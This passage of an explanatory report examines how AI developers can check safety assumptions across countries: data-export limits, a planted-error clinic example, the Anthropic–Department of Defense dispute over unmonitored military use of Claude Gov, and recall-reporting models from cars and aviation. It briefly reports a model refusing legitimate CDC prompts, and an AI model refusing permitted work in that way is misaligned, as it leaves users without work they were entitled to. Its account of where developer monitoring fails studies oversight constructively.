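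An authority has more influence over companies in its own country. The French insurer chose and pays the clinic, so it could make payment conditional on monthly reports. The vendor could ask the insurer to do this even if no authority is involved.

### Rules that keep data from leaving

Some restrictions on data depend on where the recipient is, while others apply even if the recipient is next door.

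| Restriction | What it mainly blocks | What the vendor can probably still get |
|---|---|---|
| EU transfer rules | Personal data, unless the recipient meets certain conditions | Records under a suitable contract, and anonymous totals |
| China's export rules | Large exports of personal data, and anything officials class as "important" | Small samples and some totals |
| Data-residency contract | Whatever the contract names | Whatever it leaves out |
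| Bank or medical secrecy | Files about identifiable clients or patients | Totals, or files with consent |
| Military classification | Nearly everything | What the customer chooses to release |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company send personal data abroad if the European Commission considers the destination's protection adequate, or if the recipient accepts safeguards such as standard contract clauses. It also allows narrow exceptions, including explicit consent. EU regulators count remote access as a transfer, such as when a vendor's engineer in Ohio opens a session on a server in Frankfurt. They also count it as a transfer when a host in Frankfurt sends a Moroccan patient's session back to Casablanca, even though the data came from there.

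These rules make individual records hard to move but rarely stop the vendor from testing an assumption. The regulation doesn't cover anonymous information, so the vendor's US staff can receive a report that 31 of 3,000 patients were under 16.

China's rules are stricter, even though the government relaxed them in March 2024. Most companies can use a standard contract or a certification to export sensitive personal information, including health records, about fewer than 10,000 people in a calendar year. For 10,000 or more, the company needs a security assessment by China's internet regulator. If the vendor took its monthly sample of 3,000 patients from clinics in China, it would pass 10,000 in April. Chinese law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, so a clinic in Shanghai could be penalized in China for obeying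 an order from French authorities.

Customers can also impose limits through data-residency contracts, which name the region where their data must stay. Unless the contract restricts access as well as storage, the vendor's engineers may still read the data from abroad. The contract should also specify whether figures calculated from the customer's data count as the customer's data. Otherwise the vendor may not know whether it can send a monthly count of children to its own head office.

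Secrecy rules limit who may see a file, wherever that person is. A Swiss bank employee who reveals a client's details can go to prison, and doctors in most countries have a duty of confidentiality. A bank that uses AI to assess loans could still tell the developer how often staff overruled the AI.

Together, these restrictions mean the vendor will have the most detailed evidence from the countries and customers with the loosest rules, and these may not be typical.

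### What Anthropic could see of military use

A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how to monitor AI in an air-gapped environment, where computers have no connection to outside networks. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has made some facts about such monitoring public.

The Department has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists facts that neither side disputes. Anthropic's commercial safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The company has no direct view of how the Department uses the model and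 no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

That policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. In a safety case, both prohibitions would be assumptions about how the model is used. The Department had accepted the policy, but Anthropic couldn't measure whether the Department was complying. Anthropic said that, apart from the negotiations over these limits, it had received only positive feedback from its government customers. That is weak evidence of compliance, since a customer can be just as pleased with a prohibited use.

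Anthropic told an appeals court in April 2026 that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. These tests could help estimate failure rates on classified tasks, but not how often staff use the model for them.

Monitoring could have hurt Anthropic commercially. In early 2026, after the company refused to drop the two prohibitions, the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The California court found that the government's risk assessment had relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, which the government later backed away from. A developer therefore has a reason not to ask to see classified use, since asking may make it look like a security risk.

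Another option is to train the model to refuse forbidden uses. This can block legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic corrected the problem after learning of it. Users tend to notice and report such refusals, but customers have no reason to complain when a forbidden use succeeds.

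Training a model to refuse can also create legal trouble. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted 2–1 to uphold the Department's exclusion of Anthropic. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" it under the relevant statute, whatever Anthropic's motive. A month earlier, the California court had set aside a parallel designation under a statute with a narrower definition. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

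The Department could test the two assumptions itself by having someone with the right clearance examine the prompts with the highest risk scores and tell Anthropic only whether any broke the policy. Anthropic would have to trust that the reviewer had checked them properly. Even a count might reveal too much, because a jump in prompts could show that an operation was under way. In Europe, the AI Act would not help with a purely military system, because it exempts systems developed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

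### How customer location biases the evidence

Developers also lack data from countries where they don't sell. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, for example, but people there can disguise their location with a virtual private network or buy access from a reseller abroad. The developer then records their use under another country.

Suppose a reseller in Singapore passes on sessions from a country where the developer doesn't sell, and these make up 30% of all the sessions that seem to come from Singapore. Suppose also that people check the AI's answers in 95% of the genuine Singapore sessions but only 50% of the others. The developer will measure 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5% for Singapore, which is too low, and will have no figure for the other country. A survey probably won't help, since customers in that country could lose their accounts if they admit where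 they are.

Language differences can also hide problems. A classifier that finds misuse in English may miss it in Arabic, so a low count of flagged Arabic sessions could be falsely reassuring. The triage assistant might also recognise "pressure on my chest" but not the phrase a patient in Casablanca would use.

Work practices vary just as much. Suppose clinicians in the vendor's home country read each recommendation as it arrives, but at the foreign clinics, one clinician approves the whole day's recommendations for several sites each evening. The safety case assumes that clinicians catch at least 90% of the assistant's errors, and therefore that at most 2 urgent cases per 100,000 consultations get a routine appointment.

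| | Home | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations a month | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Urgent cases that the assistant marks as routine | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Share of these that clinicians catch | 94% | 60% | 87.2% |
| Errors that reach patients | 0.96 | 1.60 | 2.56 |
| Errors that reach patients, per 100,000 consultations | 1.2 | 8.0 | 2.56 |

The assumption is false overall, although it seems safe from the vendor's test at home. The vendor plants 400 wrong recommendations there, and clinicians catch 376, or 94% (95% confidence interval roughly 91% to 96%). Patients abroad face almost seven times the risk of patients at home. Consultations abroad make up one fifth of the total but produce more than three fifths of the errors that reach patients.

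Planting 4,000 errors at home would narrow the interval to about 93–95% but would not reveal the problem abroad. Planting 50 errors abroad almost certainly would, because the clinicians there would catch about 30 of them. Clinicians with a true catch rate of 90% would catch 40 or fewer only about 2% of the time.

The vendor should also apply the 90% limit to each country separately. If the foreign clinics had only 5% of the consultations, the overall share would be 92.3% and the assumption would hold on average, but the risk to each patient abroad would stay the same.

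### How other industries report events abroad

In 1999 and early 2000, Ford replaced Firestone tyres on vehicles in Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and several other countries after treads peeled off. The companies blamed much of the trouble on local conditions such as heat, high speeds and underinflated tyres. They had no clear duty to report the replacements to the US regulator, NHTSA. Firestone recalled millions of tyres in the US in August 2000, and NHTSA eventually linked more than 200 US deaths to tyre failures.

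Congress passed the TREAD Act later that year. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information About Foreign Safety Recalls and Campaigns* (2001) proposed rules to carry out the part on foreign recalls. Under the current rules, a manufacturer that decides on a safety recall or similar campaign abroad must tell the agency within five working days, as NHTSA's *Foreign Recalls and Campaigns* explains. This applies if the manufacturer sells an identical or "substantially similar" product in the US. If a foreign government ordered the recall, the manufacturer must include a copy of the order and an English translation, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). A manufacturer that has already filed a US report on the same defect doesn't have to report the foreign recall.

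Under this rule, a manufacturer can't quietly treat a defect as a local problem. But the duty starts only when someone decides on a recall, which may be long after the first failures. The rule would also need adapting for software, because the triage vendor can correct a fault in every country on the same day without ever announcing a foreign recall. A rule for AI could instead apply whenever experience in one country leads a developer to change or restrict a system for safety reasons. The developer would then have to explain why the system changed, and which assumption failed, to regulators wherever it sells a product that uses the same model.

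US medical device rules apply earlier because they cover individual injuries. The FDA expects a manufacturer to report a death or serious injury abroad if the manufacturer sells the same or a similar device in the US. If the triage assistant is a medical device in the US, the vendor would have to report the heart attack in Lyon within 30 days of learning about it. But neither the FDA nor the vendor can make the hospital report it.

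Aviation deals with this through the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Its Annex 8 sets rules for keeping aircraft safe to fly and gives separate duties to the State of Registry, where the aircraft is registered, and the State of Design, which oversees the organisation that designed it. According to Sofema Online's *ICAO Annex 8 State Responsibilities Related to Design & Production*, the State of Registry must have a system for sending information about faults in aeroplanes over 5,700 kg and helicopters over 3,175 kg to the organisation responsible for the design. The State of Design must in turn send all mandatory safety information to the States of Registry, according to a working paper from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

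Each government can give orders only to organisations under its own control. If a Moroccan airline finds a crack in a US-designed aircraft, Morocco's authority can require a report that the FAA cannot, and the manufacturer can use that report to check its own calculations. The UK follows the same approach in the CAA's *AMC1 T.A.501(3)*, which calls for faults to be reported to the operator, the design organisation and the State of Registry.

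Even a good system can pass on only what somebody reports. After the Lion Air flight that preceded the first 737 MAX crash, nobody seems to have told the engineer about the automatic nose-down movements, so Boeing could not have learned about them through any treaty.

Countries don't register AI deployments as they do aircraft, but they could require reports from the deployers they license. Morocco, for example, licenses its clinics and could require them to report certain facts to the developers of their AI products, even if those developers are in the US. It could do this without a treaty, though a treaty would make other countries more likely to do the same.

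### What could work for AI

A vendor that can't export patients' records can sometimes have them analyzed where they are stored. Clinics in each country run the same program, which returns four numbers: consultations sampled, patients under 16, errors planted, and planted errors caught. The vendor adds up the numbers and compares countries. This satisfies most transfer and secrecy rules if nobody can identify a patient from the totals.

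A privacy rule that hides small counts can remove most of the data if it is applied to each clinic separately. A clinic with 500 consultations a month, 1% of them with children, will average five consultations with children. A rule that hid every count below 10 would conceal about 97% of such clinics' results. If a trusted local organisation adds up the clinics' counts before applying the rule, the vendor gets a usable figure for the country.

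The vendor also needs someone in each country who is allowed to open the files, because it can't investigate a surprising total itself. If clinicians in one country catch only 60% of planted errors, this reviewer might find that they approve recommendations in batches. The reviewer could also check that the countries count the same things, since one country's clinics might count a trained nurse as a clinician while another's count only doctors.

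Regulators can agree to share information they already have. Medical device regulators exchange confidential reports on serious problems through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. A similar arrangement for AI might let Moroccan and French authorities connect the clinic's session with the hospital's record of the heart attack. But most such agreements deal with incidents, so they would reveal a false assumption only after somebody was hurt. Authorities may also be reluctant to share bad news about their own hospitals. The vendor learns nothing if the regulators keep the information private, so the agreement should let them pass findings on to the developer, as Annex 8 requires for aircraft faults.

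The vendor can probably achieve more by making reports a condition of supply. It controls access to its product, so it can suspend the Casablanca clinic within minutes, which no French authority can do. It could also start small in each new country. With 2,000 consultations a month instead of 20,000, a failure rate of 8 in 100,000 would mean about one failure every six months instead of 1.6 a month. The vendor could plant its 50 errors during the first month and expand only if clinicians caught enough of them. If a country's law forbids even totals to leave, the vendor could choose not to sell there and limit its safety case to other countries.

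This doesn't work if the customer runs an open-weight model or has a copy the developer can't switch off. It also requires a customer who needs the product more than the developer needs the sale. The Casablanca clinic might agree to monthly reports to keep its assistant. But the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and when Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors.
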